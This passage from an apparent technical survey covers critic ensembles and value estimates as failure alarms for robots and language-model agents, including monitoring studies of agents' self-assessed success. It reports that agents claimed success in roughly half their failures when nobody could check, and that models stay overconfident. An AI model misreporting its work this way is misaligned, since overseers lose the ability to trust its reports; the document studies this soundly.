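Bootstrapping can make critics agree even when their information is poor. Suppose a doorway leads straight to the stairwell from the table, with no reward on the way and γ = 0.9. If each critic learns from its own estimate for the stairwell, the five targets for the doorway are 1.8, 4.5, 7.2, 9.9 and 12.6. Their standard deviation is 3.8, so the alarm sounds one step before the robot reaches the unfamiliar stairwell. But many methods train all the critics towards one target, such as the lowest of the five. Every critic then learns the cautious value of 1.8 for the doorway, and the disagreement disappears.

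Shared targets can even turn the penalty for disagreement into a bonus. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) analysed targets equal to the mean minus the standard deviation. Because a network uses the same weights for every state, lowering its estimate in one state can raise it in another. If the second estimate rises by half as much as the first falls, a penalty of 2 in the first state becomes a bonus of 1 in the second. With independent targets, the program subtracts the standard deviation only after training. A standard deviation is never negative, so subtracting it cannot create a bonus. In 221 of 1,000 simulations with simple linear critics and random data, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one action.

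The choice between independent and shared targets also affected performance. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross mazes using recordings of runs along arbitrary paths. With 64 critics and independent targets, it scored 73 and 71 in the two versions of the largest maze, compared with 40 and 48 for the best earlier method in their comparison. With shared targets, the robot failed completely, although the two programs differed by only two lines of code. On easier walking tasks, four critics sharing the lowest estimate did as well as four independent ones. With 64 critics, the shared version did much worse on 7 of 12 tasks.

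These scores do not measure how often the spread would have warned of a failure. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that independent critics sometimes needed an extra penalty, like the one in CQL, when the recordings came only from experts. They argue that an ensemble cannot accurately predict the value of worse actions without examples of them.

Training 64 independent critics ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one. Ensembles that share most of a network need less compute, but they were unreliable in the mazes. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) proposes a single model whose prediction error matches the variance of an ensemble, but it proves this only for infinitely wide networks.

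### Lowering the target when critics disagree

Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, a paper from the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, subtract a further penalty from the lowest estimate. Their method, Ensemble Std, uses this target for every critic:

r + γ · (Q_min − α · σ)

With α = 0.5, the method assigns the stairwell a value of 2 − 0.5 × 4.24 = −0.12 and the corridor a value of 7.73. Soffair and Katz contrast this with the fixed pessimism of taking a minimum, but the minimum also falls further below the mean when critics disagree more. With two critics, the lower estimate is exactly the mean minus σ, so the method amounts to subtracting (1 + α)σ from the mean instead of σ.

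They added the penalty to TD3 and to SAC, another common method with two critics, and tested both on six simulated robots with four values of α. Average returns rose by 9% to 19% with TD3 and by 14% to 19% with SAC. TD3's best average gain, 18.5%, was not statistically significant, and much of it came from one robot, Ant, on which plain TD3's results varied enormously between runs. Offline, the best of four settings for each type of data raised average scores by 11.8% on data from untrained agents, 4.3% on data from partly trained agents and 6.5% on expert data. Reporting only the best setting probably overstates these gains.

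Soffair and Katz measure the spread between critics' value estimates, which fell on most offline tasks. Despite the paper's title, they do not measure overestimation, because they do not compare those estimates with the returns the agents actually obtained. The critics all learn from one target, so they could agree more closely on a value that is still too high. An alarm that relies on disagreement might even miss more dangers after training that reduces the spread.

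### Adding random priors

Osband and colleagues keep critics' estimates different where there are no data by adding a fixed random network, called a *prior function*, to each critic. Training changes only the other part of the critic, so that the sum of the two parts fits the data. Suppose a familiar state is worth 8, and two critics' priors output 3 and −2 there. Their trainable parts learn to output 5 and 10, so both sums are 8. If the priors output −4 and 6 in an unfamiliar state, there are no data to train the other parts to cancel the difference, and the critics will probably disagree. This could help failure critics trained only on safe runs, because their priors can keep them from all predicting zero in states outside those runs.

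The experiments tested exploration, in which the agent seeks out states where a critic's estimate is high instead of avoiding uncertain states. In one task, the agent made up to 60 left-or-right moves in a row, and only one full sequence gave a positive total reward. Ensembles of 20 critics without priors did better than random exploration, but only those with added priors could learn the longest versions of the task. In another task, the agent had to swing up a hanging pole and received a small penalty whenever it moved the cart. Only the ensemble with priors earned a positive reward.

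The choice of prior matters. Weng (2023), in *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that priors designed to differ as much as possible worked better than random ones on control and exploration tasks. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) compared two kinds of random prior on an artificial prediction task and found that one gave better-calibrated uncertainty. None of these experiments measured missed dangers or false alarms.

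### Training critics to disagree

Danesh and colleagues instead give the critics examples of unfamiliar conditions. They collect ordinary data in a simulator and then collect more after changing its physics, for instance by making the robot heavier. The critics learn normally from the ordinary data. On the changed data, an extra term penalizes each critic for matching its own target:

exp( −(Q − target)² / 2δ² )

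This term is 1 for a perfect match. With δ = 0.01, the paper's setting, an error of 0.03 reduces it to about 0.01. The term pushes each critic away from its target but not away from the other critics, so two critics that make the same error would both satisfy it. The method relies on the critics' different starting weights to prevent that.

The researchers tested the method on versions of Ant with increasingly heavy bodies. They set the alarm's threshold from 100 runs under familiar conditions. In all three stages of training, the critics' variance separated familiar body masses from unfamiliar ones. Two established pessimistic ensemble methods, PBRL and RORL, failed to separate them, and two other methods separated them in only some stages. The researchers plotted the results but did not give detection rates. Variance fell and returns rose as the range of training conditions got closer to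 the test conditions.

They also used the variance to decide whether a policy was ready for a real four-legged robot. They recorded ten runs of a safe default controller on that robot. After training with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the simulated body, the critics' variance on these recordings was above the threshold. The researchers widened the range to 3 kg and trained further, which brought the variance below the threshold. The robot then completed every one-minute trial on three surfaces, including trials with a 3 kg load. These trials don't show whether the rejected policy would have failed.

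Danesh and colleagues warn that low variance does not prove conditions are familiar unless training covered the full range of possible conditions. They varied one property at a time, so the critics' estimates might still agree for a combination that was absent from training, such as a heavy load on a slippery floor.

### Testing value uncertainty as a detector

In an early test, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used uncertainty about the value of the chosen action to detect unfamiliar situations. Ensembles gave reliable results, and their accuracy rose as the environment became more different from training. A less computationally demanding substitute, *dropout*, randomly switches off parts of one network to vary its estimates, but it did not produce higher uncertainty estimates in unfamiliar situations. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro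 (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found that ensembles did best of three methods. Osband and colleagues had already proved that training on many copies of the same data leaves the spread of dropout's estimates unchanged. The spread therefore does not reflect how much evidence there is, which is one reason dropout can fail.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, compared value uncertainty with detectors that do not use values. Their own detector learns how one state leads to the next. Each of its five networks uses the previous state and a compressed version of the new state to reconstruct the new state. The detector raises an alarm if all five reconstructions are poor. For each of four simulated tasks, they ran 1,000 episodes without changes,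 500 with random disturbances to the agent's actions and 500 with changed physics, such as different gravity. The table shows areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Rare states, value uncertainty | Rare states, transitions | Changed physics, value uncertainty | Changed physics, transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.583 | 0.714 |
| Ant | 0.877 | 0.936 | 0.376 | 0.860 |
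| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| CartPole | 0.755 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.737 |

Value uncertainty was good at identifying rarely visited states, but much worse at identifying changed physics. On Ant it did worse than guessing, because uncertainty tended to be lower under the changed physics than under the original. A critic's only inputs are the current state and action. If gravity doubles, the robot may still be in a familiar position at a familiar speed, so those inputs don't show that the next step will go differently. The transition detector can pick up the difference once that step has happened.

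Prashant and colleagues used dropout to estimate value uncertainty, so an ensemble might have done better. Danesh and colleagues' critics did detect changes in body mass, but those critics had been trained on examples of such changes.

Detectors that don't use value estimates also have weaknesses. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that leading detectors missed disturbances that persist from one step to the next, such as a smudge on a camera lens that causes the same error in every image. Their detector, DEXTER, looks for unusual patterns over many steps and reliably caught these disturbances. But in Prashant and colleagues' tests on Ant, it scored 0.829 for disturbed actions and only 0.512 for changed physics.

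Several recent detectors measure uncertainty in other parts of a robot's software. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses disagreement between networks that predict what happens next. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines the novelty of recent camera images with uncertainty about which action to take, and needs only a few successful runs for calibration. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares variants of a robot's model. On 12 sets of simulated tasks with changed objects, positions or surroundings, its average area for detecting failed runs was 0.866, compared with 0.814 for a method that measures how much the robot's sampled actions vary. Its balanced accuracy was also higher (76% compared with 71%), but its alarms came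 later on average. These figures are for detecting failures rather than unfamiliar states, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

### Unfamiliar states and dangerous states

Unfamiliarity and failure often go together. The 2020 study found that agents earned less when uncertainty was higher. But a new state can be harmless and a familiar one deadly, as these invented estimates from five failure critics show:

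| State | Risk estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy bridge with many recorded falls | 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| New ramp | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| New ledge, with a shared error | 0.01 from every critic | 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 |

An alarm for a standard deviation above 0.1 would sound only on the ramp, the only safe place of the three. An alarm for a mean above 0.5 would sound only on the bridge. Using both would catch the bridge but would also raise a false alarm on the ramp and still miss the ledge.

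Real detectors have the same difficulty. The 2026 perturbation study notes that successful runs can also look unlike the training data, so an unfamiliar run is not necessarily a failing one. Haider, Roscher and Herd (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, compared several detectors and found it hard to separate harmless unfamiliar events from unsafe ones. They add that standard tests can be misleading, depending on how the tester defines "unknown". If any change in gravity counts as unknown, a detector that recognizes the change in every run will score perfectly, even if the robot copes well with most of the changes.

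Measuring disagreement about value can avoid some of the false alarms that novelty detection raises. If a robot enters a room with an unfamiliar wall colour, a detector of new images may raise an alarm, but critics that have learned to ignore colour will still agree. However, reward critics can also disagree when there is no danger, such as when a box might contain 1 point or 100. An alarm should therefore measure disagreement between failure critics where there are enough examples of failure to train them.

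## Value functions as failure alarms for robots and language-model agents

A simulator can restart a robot from the same state thousands of times, so researchers can compare a critic's estimate with the real failure rate. Fontanari and colleagues made the most careful such comparison. They tested their critic's estimates of whether the robot would reach a goal before failing, using 1,000 states from each of two tasks. They ran the simulator 4,000 times from each state, and fewer than 4.5% of the states had success rates too close to the required 99% to classify.

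### Missed dangers for a drone and a hopping robot

In the first task, a drone has to overtake an opponent and fly through a gate before it, while keeping out of its airflow. The drone doesn't know exactly how its opponent will accelerate. In the second, Hopper has to reach a finish line without falling while random disturbances change its speed. The rival method, LCRL, assumes every disturbance will be the worst possible.

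At the standard thresholds, the new critic missed fewer dangers than LCRL on the drone task and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. LCRL matched the new critic's rate of missed dangers only with a stricter threshold, which raised its false-alarm rate above 6%. On Hopper, the new critic raised almost no false alarms, and its median rate of missed dangers was about four percentage points lower than LCRL's, though the best runs of the two methods were very close.

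A method that correctly accounted for the worst case would miss no dangers, so LCRL's misses must be learning errors. Fontanari and colleagues suggest that LCRL never found the worst disturbances on Hopper. Even without such errors, worst-case reasoning can make an alarm useless. In a toy problem where the noise could be four times as strong as the controls but rarely was, LCRL rated every state outside the goal as hopeless.

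### Why the critic needs a goal

The failure-only critic that called every Hopper state dangerous had to satisfy just two conditions:

V(s) = 0 if the robot has failed, and V(s) = E[V(s′)] otherwise

A critic that outputs zero everywhere satisfies both conditions, so training doesn't correct it. Adding a goal, where V must be 1, rules out that solution. If every run eventually ends in success or failure, only the true probability of success satisfies all three conditions.

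Part of the failure-only critic's error may arise because the test counted only falls within 500 steps, while the critic had no time limit. A robot with a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step has a 95% chance of surviving 500 steps but less than a 1% chance of surviving 50,000. Given enough time, almost every state does lead to a fall. For a robot whose task has no natural end, such as permanent patrol, the critic would need an artificial time limit or a discount on later falls.

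### Handing control to a backup policy

Fontanari and colleagues also used the critic to decide when a cautious backup policy should take over from a fast policy that had never trained with disturbances. The critic estimated the backup's chance of success, and the robot switched policies when that estimate was about to drop below 99%, which was meant to be early enough for the backup to save the robot.

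| Largest disturbance | Success, fast policy alone | Success with the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.15 m/s (as in the critic's training) | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| 0.20 m/s | 83.1% | 91.0% |

At the trained noise level, the alarm and backup together prevented about 70% of failures, but the success rate fell short of the intended 99%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the critic having learned from the backup's runs, while the fast policy took Hopper into different states. An alarm trained on one policy and used on another has this problem even when the robot and the task stay the same.

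The method also needs a simulator while the robot is running, because at every step it simulates 100 possible next states and averages the critic's estimates for them.

### Early warnings for a humanoid robot

A failure critic can also learn how badly things will go, as the FOCAL hazard critic does. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, trained one for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Its safety signal ℓ is above zero when the robot is losing its balance or has hit an obstacle, and the value is the highest signal still to come:

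V(s) = max{ ℓ(s), V(s′) }

A positive value means a violation lies ahead. With ordinary one-step bootstrapping, this warning moves back only one step per update, so a fall 100 steps after a push takes many updates to affect the estimate at the push. Chen and colleagues instead use the highest signal over a random number of recorded steps, up to 200. They only sometimes include the critic's own estimate for the last of these states, and they do so less often when the stretch is longer.

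They score early warning as the share of the time before a run becomes unsafe that is still left when the alarm sounds. If a run becomes unsafe at step 100 and the alarm sounds at step 20, the score is 80%. They also count missed dangers, which they call false positives. The last column of the table is for a critic trained directly on the outcomes of recorded runs, without bootstrapping.

| Test | Early warning, one-step | Early warning, multi-step | Missed, one-step | Missed, multi-step | Missed, direct |
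|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 22% | 100% | 49% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 22% | 98% | 60% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Obstacles, simulated | 23% | 99% | 60% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 62% | 81% | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Obstacles, real robot | 14% | 74% | 72% | 31% | 23% |

The multi-step method was far better than one-step bootstrapping, but both it and the direct method did much worse on the real robot. In those tests, the researchers pushed the robot or threw balls at it, then applied critics trained in simulation to the recordings. The direct method also missed at least a fifth of the dangers, so bootstrapping can't be the main cause of the poor results. Chen and colleagues suspect noisy sensors, and point out that on flat ground a version that looked only about two steps ahead did slightly better than the one in the table.

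Neither score penalizes false alarms, so an alarm that never switched off would get 100% for early warning and miss nothing. The paper's accuracy curves suggest this did not happen in simulation, but its main results for the real robot include no false-alarm rate.

### Progress estimates for robots that follow instructions

Many newer robots run on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of these models learn by imitating people and never receive a reward, so they have no value estimates. A value-based alarm for them requires training a separate critic.

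In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a value function for robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Every step subtracts one point and a failed run ends with a large penalty, so the value is minus the number of steps left in a successful run and strongly negative in a failed one. They rescaled it to lie between −1 and 0. Their method, RECAP, uses the value function to mark which recorded actions were better than expected, and it roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

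This value mixes delay with danger, which weakens it as an alarm. If failure counts as −1, a robot that is sure to succeed but still needs a fifth of the maximum time scores −0.2. So does a robot that is about to finish but has a 20% chance of dropping the cup. The critic's output could distinguish the two cases, since it gives a probability for each of 201 possible values, but RECAP uses only the average. Amin and colleagues show the value dropping at mistakes in a few example runs but give no detection rates. When Qin and colleagues tested a critic of this type, its estimates usually didn't fall after a mistake.

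*ValueFormer* produces two numbers for each frame of video showing two robot arms assembling a sandwich from six ingredients. The first is a smooth progress value. In a successful run, its target rises from about 0.23 to 1. In a failed run, the target follows the same curve until the stage where the mistake happened, then decays. The second is a failure signal, trained on intervals that people marked as mistakes.

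The usual training target is zero for every frame of a failed run. The paper rejects this target because it trains the network to predict failure from normal early frames. But for frames that look the same in successful and failed runs, the network would learn an average of the two targets, which reflects the chance of failing later. The new target removes that information, so the progress value responds to a mistake only once it has begun.

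The alarm uses the second number, the failure signal. In one example, the robot skipped the lettuce, and the failure signal reached its maximum while the progress value barely moved. The researchers could not get a single output to both track progress and signal failure. The alarm here is therefore a trained mistake detector that shares a network with a value function.

Its best training data came free of charge, from a log of when human operators took over. Operators react late, so the target marks the mistake as starting 1.5 seconds before the takeover. The paper compares detectors trained with and without these takeovers on 24 new runs, at thresholds that flagged 5% of normal frames:

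| | Marked mistakes only | With operator takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes flagged before the operator reacted | 35% | 95% |
| Median warning before the takeover | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.69 | 0.94 |

At two frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means about seven false positives in a typical 73-second run, so a practical alarm would have to wait for several positive readings in a row. The test also measures agreement with the operators, who may have missed some mistakes and stepped in needlessly at other times. All the data come from one task at one station.

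*Robometer* (2026) raises an alarm when predicted progress falls or stalls over a short window, without a separate failure signal. In its examples, the estimate falls sharply after the robot drops or spills something. The alarm is therefore useful for stopping a run early, but it comes too late to prevent the drop or spill.

### Alarms that read actions or internal features

Other detectors look for signs that the robot's model is uncertain, rather than measuring progress. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two of them. A robot typically plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first part and plans again, so successive plans overlap. The first detector measures how much the overlapping parts differ, relative to the robot's speed. The second measures how far the network's last-layer activity is from its activity on the training data. Neither needs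 examples of failure, and together they slow the robot's model by only 1% to 2%.

They tested the detectors on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each task and robot model. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures caught. For the model π0.5, the average score was 0.83 for disagreement between plans, 0.72 for the network's activity and 0.77 for the two combined. Scores on individual tasks varied much more. In the kitchen task, disagreement between plans scored 0.99 and the network's activity 0.62, while in the drawer task the network's activity did slightly better.

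*ValueFormer* also monitored a π0.5 robot and scored 0.82 on the same kind of measure, up from 0.38 without the takeovers. This score is hard to compare with the 0.77 because one detector had to identify bad frames and the other had to identify failed runs. Each study tested only one kind of detector. The score also depends on how common failures are, since random guessing scores about the share of cases that are failures. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, finds that progress models are also hard to compare because their outputs range from a success probability for one image to a percentage for a whole video.

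The two approaches should miss different failures. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detectors can overlook a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its plans stay consistent and its network's activity looks normal. *FailureSpot* (2026) also describes failed runs in which successive plans remained very similar. A progress estimate could catch these failures, and *Robometer* shows examples where the estimate stayed low while a robot smoothly carried out the wrong task. But a progress estimate may react too slowly to jerky movements that occur before anything has gone wrong. This is a good reason to use both approaches. Agia's *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does so by pairing a consistency check with a vision-language model that judges progress.

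### Measuring a language-model agent's chances

Language-model agents write code, operate software and carry out other tasks in many steps. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* measures their chance of success from a given step by rerunning them:

1. Take a failed run and repeat its recorded commands to restore the files and messages exactly as they were after a given step.
2. Let the agent continue from there eight times with the remaining budget, and count how often it succeeds.
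3. Do this at regular intervals, then add steps where the success rate falls sharply, with up to 32 continuations at each side of the largest fall.
4. Find the *point of no return*, the first step after which the chance of success is below 15% with 95% confidence.

Eight failures out of eight are not enough for that last step, because the upper bound is still 25%. The bound falls to 10% with 24 failures out of 24.

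The main agent attempted 150 real software problems eight times each, and the researchers analysed 47 of its failed runs. The largest drop in the chance of success typically came 28% of the way through a run, and in 35 of the 47 it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. The step where it occurred was usually harmless, such as reading a file, but the agent then adopted a wrong diagnosis. The point of no return came a median of six steps later. In 30 runs the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, with no single cause.

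Four frontier models judged the transcripts and gave 188 answers about where the runs first went wrong, but only seven answers named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. At two thirds of the steps they named, the chance of success had not fallen. The two newest judges also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

The measured values were more useful for deciding when to restart. By the paper's calculation, restarting at the best measured point would raise expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting where a judge saw a mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. The calculation assumes that a controller using measured values would never interrupt a run that would have succeeded. In 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

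This method is useful as a reference for testing faster estimates, much like the 4,000 simulations per state for Hopper. It is impractical as an alarm because analysing each failed run took an average of 331 continuations, and about a quarter of the runs could not be restored exactly.

### Learned critics that miss the moment of failure

One faster estimate comes from the critic in PPO, a common reinforcement learning method for training language models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested such critics on mathematical reasoning, where the value is the probability that the final answer will be correct. They measured the actual probability at several points in each response by having the model continue from there, and checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction between those points. It did so 50.3% of the time at the first check and 45.9% at the last, which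 is no better than chance.

In one response, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. The measured chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.04, so an alarm for falling values would have missed the mistake. The researchers say the critic failed because it estimates each point independently and gets the same target for all of them, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

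Their own critic builds the estimate up step by step. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of V/(1 − V), because each new piece of text *a* then changes the true value by a simple amount:

change in log-odds = log( Pr[a | success] / Pr[a | failure] )

Both probabilities also depend on the text so far. If the chance of success is 50% and the model then writes something nine times as common in failed responses as in successful ones, the odds of success drop from 1 to 1/9, which lowers the chance to 10%.

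With the language model held fixed, the new critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss function. Training with the new critic still raised average math scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models. Evidently, a critic can improve training even when it is nearly useless for detecting falling values.

The test may be a little harsh, because it gives a tiny change the same weight as a collapse and the measured values are noisy. But counting only changes larger than the noise raised the new critic's accuracy to just 53.9%.

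### Asking the model whether it will succeed

A simpler way to get a value estimate is to ask a language model how likely a run is to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of each model read the run so far and estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate, 25% → 75% of the run | ROC area, 25% → 75% |
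|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% → 47% | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% → 67% | 0.49 → 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% → 17% | 0.62 → 0.52 |

The estimates fell over the course of both successful and failed runs. Claude's average drop was larger in its successes (0.46) than in its failures (0.38), so an alarm for falling confidence would have flagged successful runs slightly more often than failed ones. The samples are small, and the areas under the curve could easily be off by 0.1.

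After the run, the average estimates were still between 61% and 77%. Asking the models to look for bugs, instead of checking whether the work was correct, reduced the share of failures they rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. For GPT, this lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, so a higher threshold could have had the same effect. For the other two models, it seemed to help separate good work from bad, though the difference was not statistically significant.

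*Last Step Matters* (2026) later found a similar result across 15 combinations of models and tasks. It compared five signs of uncertainty, including agents' stated confidence. None had an average area under the ROC curve above 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Stated confidence rose to 0.85 only when the run was complete. The coding agent in the rerun experiments had usually lost its best chance long before the end of a run.

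An agent's final report is not a safe substitute either. In simulated customer service, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents claimed success in 44% to 52% of their failures when only they could act on the system, compared with 3% in a setting where a simulated customer could check the result. Experiencing failure does not by itself correct the overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models that had just seen themselves fail half the time still predicted success rates above 50%.

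Training can help a language model predict its own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small language model for stating, at each step, a confidence that matched the eventual outcome. This is close to training a critic that outputs its value estimates in words. On two text games and a simulated web shop, the area under the ROC curve for these confidences rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

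### Hard tasks and bad runs

High scores like these can be misleading, because an alarm may have learned only which tasks are hard. For example, an agent might complete an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, with equally many attempts at each. An alarm that sounds on every attempt at the hard task and never on the easy one would have an ROC area of 0.90, even though it uses no information about how a particular attempt is going.

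Real test sets are close to this. In the rerun experiments, the main agent solved 77 of the 150 problems in all eight attempts and 28 in none, so the outcome never varied for 70% of the problems. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that scored 0.841 on problems from the same collection before the agent started. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) found that predictors that read the run mostly identify the problem and the model behind the agent.

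An alarm that only tracks task difficulty still identifies likely failures, which may be all a manager needs to decide which tasks to give to a person. It is a poor guide to restarting, because a new attempt helps if the agent was unlucky but is wasted if the task is too hard for it. An alarm meant to trigger restarts has to distinguish between attempts at the same task. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tests for this in the early steps of coding runs. If an alarm estimates the probability of success, the relevant signal is how much the estimate has changed since the start of the run, when it could reflect only the difficulty of the task.

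## Using value estimates to prevent accidents during exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error could use its value estimates to cancel dangerous actions before taking them. But the estimates have to warn of a danger before the agent has had enough accidents to learn about it. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Leave no Trace* that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has got stuck in that state or a similar one. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) add in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that an agent whose only safety signal is its own failures must fail at least a few times.

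Exploration depends heavily on the untrained critic's first estimates. If the critic rates every action as safe, the robot has to fall off a ledge to learn that ledges are dangerous, and it may have to fall off several if the critic generalizes poorly. If the critic rates every action as dangerous, the robot never moves. False alarms can also last longer than missed dangers, because an accident corrects the estimate, whereas a robot that cancels an action may never find out that it was safe.

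### Checking that the agent can get back

*Leave no Trace* treats a state as dangerous if the agent can't return from it to where it started. The method trains a forward policy for the task and a reset policy for the return, and uses the reset policy's critic as the alarm:

1. The forward policy proposes an action *a* in state *s*.
2. If Q_reset(s,a) is below a threshold Q_min, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over.
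3. If the reset policy fails to bring the agent back after N attempts, a person does it by hand. This is a *hard reset*.

If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, then without discounting, Q_reset is the probability of returning. Nobody has to define failure, but early examples of failure still come from the agent's own accidents. As the reset policy improves, it can return from further away, so the alarm lets the agent explore further.

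Because a single critic is unreliable in new states, Eysenbach and colleagues normally used an ensemble of 20 and compared three ways of combining the estimates. Suppose five critics give 5, 9, 12, 15 and 19, and the threshold is 10:

| Rule | Number compared with the threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Highest estimate, 19 | Action goes ahead |
| Average | Mean estimate, 12 | Action goes ahead |
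| Pessimistic | Lowest estimate, 5 | Action cancelled |

In a small grid world, the agent explored efficiently only with the optimistic rule. With the other two, it failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. On simulated robots, the choice of rule made little difference to the number of hard resets or the final reward. The researchers suggest that ensembles help mainly by making predictions in new states less biased, whichever rule is used. A simulated robot arm with a single critic never learned to push a puck and still needed many hard resets.

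With the full method, the arm eventually matched an ordinary agent's reward with half as many hard resets. A simulated robot running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many as an ordinary agent and earned more reward. But the ordinary agent got a hard reset after every episode, whether or not anything had gone wrong, so part of the reduction came from automating routine returns to the starting state. Allowing four reset attempts instead of one cut the arm's hard resets by a further factor of 2.5, though extra attempts don't stop the puck from leaving the table.

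Changing only the threshold gives better evidence about the alarm. In the grid world, raising it from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. For the robot arm, raising it to 80, out of a maximum of 100, cut hard resets by 33% with nearly the same reward.

### Failing first where failure is cheap

Srinivasan and colleagues move the early accidents to a place where they do little harm. Their method, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), first trains its failure critic on an easier task, for instance in a simulator or with the robot moving slowly. During this pretraining, the agent prefers actions whose estimated risk is just under the limit, because these are the most informative about where safety ends. On the real task, the critic filters the agent's actions:

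1. The policy proposes several actions.
2. The program discards those with an estimated risk above a limit, 0.1 by default.
3. It picks one of the rest, favouring those the policy prefers.
4. If none are left, it takes the proposed action with the lowest estimated risk.

With SQRL, a simulated four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 m/s, roughly a third as often as one trained without the critic. A simulated hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method, but the agent without a critic got better at rotating it. The researchers say that the critic can be overly cautious on this task. These counts leave out accidents during pretraining, so SQRL shifts some failures to pretraining as well as preventing others, which is worthwhile if the early failures happen in a simulator.

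The critic also gives little weight to distant failures. With its default discount of 0.7, a failure that is certain to happen in six steps scores 0.7⁶ = 0.12, and the filter blocks the action. At seven steps, the score is 0.08 and the filter allows the action. The robot can therefore keep walking towards a fall until six steps remain, which is safe only if it can stop within six steps.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the discounted risk below the limit, assuming that the critic is exact and that the pretraining data cover every state and action the agent meets later. The second assumption brings back the circular problem, since a robot running at 0.4 m/s gets into positions that it rarely reached at 0.3 m/s.

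Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues proposed in 2020, also trains a failure critic in advance, using recorded data that include violations. When the estimated risk of a proposed action is too high, a recovery policy takes control. It learns only to reduce the estimated risk, so the task policy can focus on reward. In their experiments, the method balanced successes against violations better than earlier methods, including SQRL.

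A recovery policy is useful when every action the task policy proposes is dangerous, because a filter then has no safe action to choose. But the recovery policy learns from the same critic that triggers the alarm. If the critic underestimates the risk of a state, the alarm may not go off, and the recovery policy may even steer the agent towards that state.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, needs no pretraining, so its early failures are the agent's own. Failure critics tend to underestimate cost, as an earlier section explained, and CSC counters this by reversing the sign of the penalty in conservative Q-learning. The critic minimizes

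α · ( E_{a∼data}[Q_C(s,a)] − E_{a∼π}[Q_C(s,a)] ) + ½ · E[ (Q_C(s,a) − target)² ]

The amount that CQL subtracts from an action's value is thus added to its estimated risk. This amount is α · (π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1), where π is the current policy and π_β(a|s) is the action's share of the data. With α = 0.5, if an action makes up 20% of the data but the policy now takes it 30% of the time, its estimated risk rises by 0.25. If the policy takes an action as often as it appears in the data, the estimated risk doesn't change.

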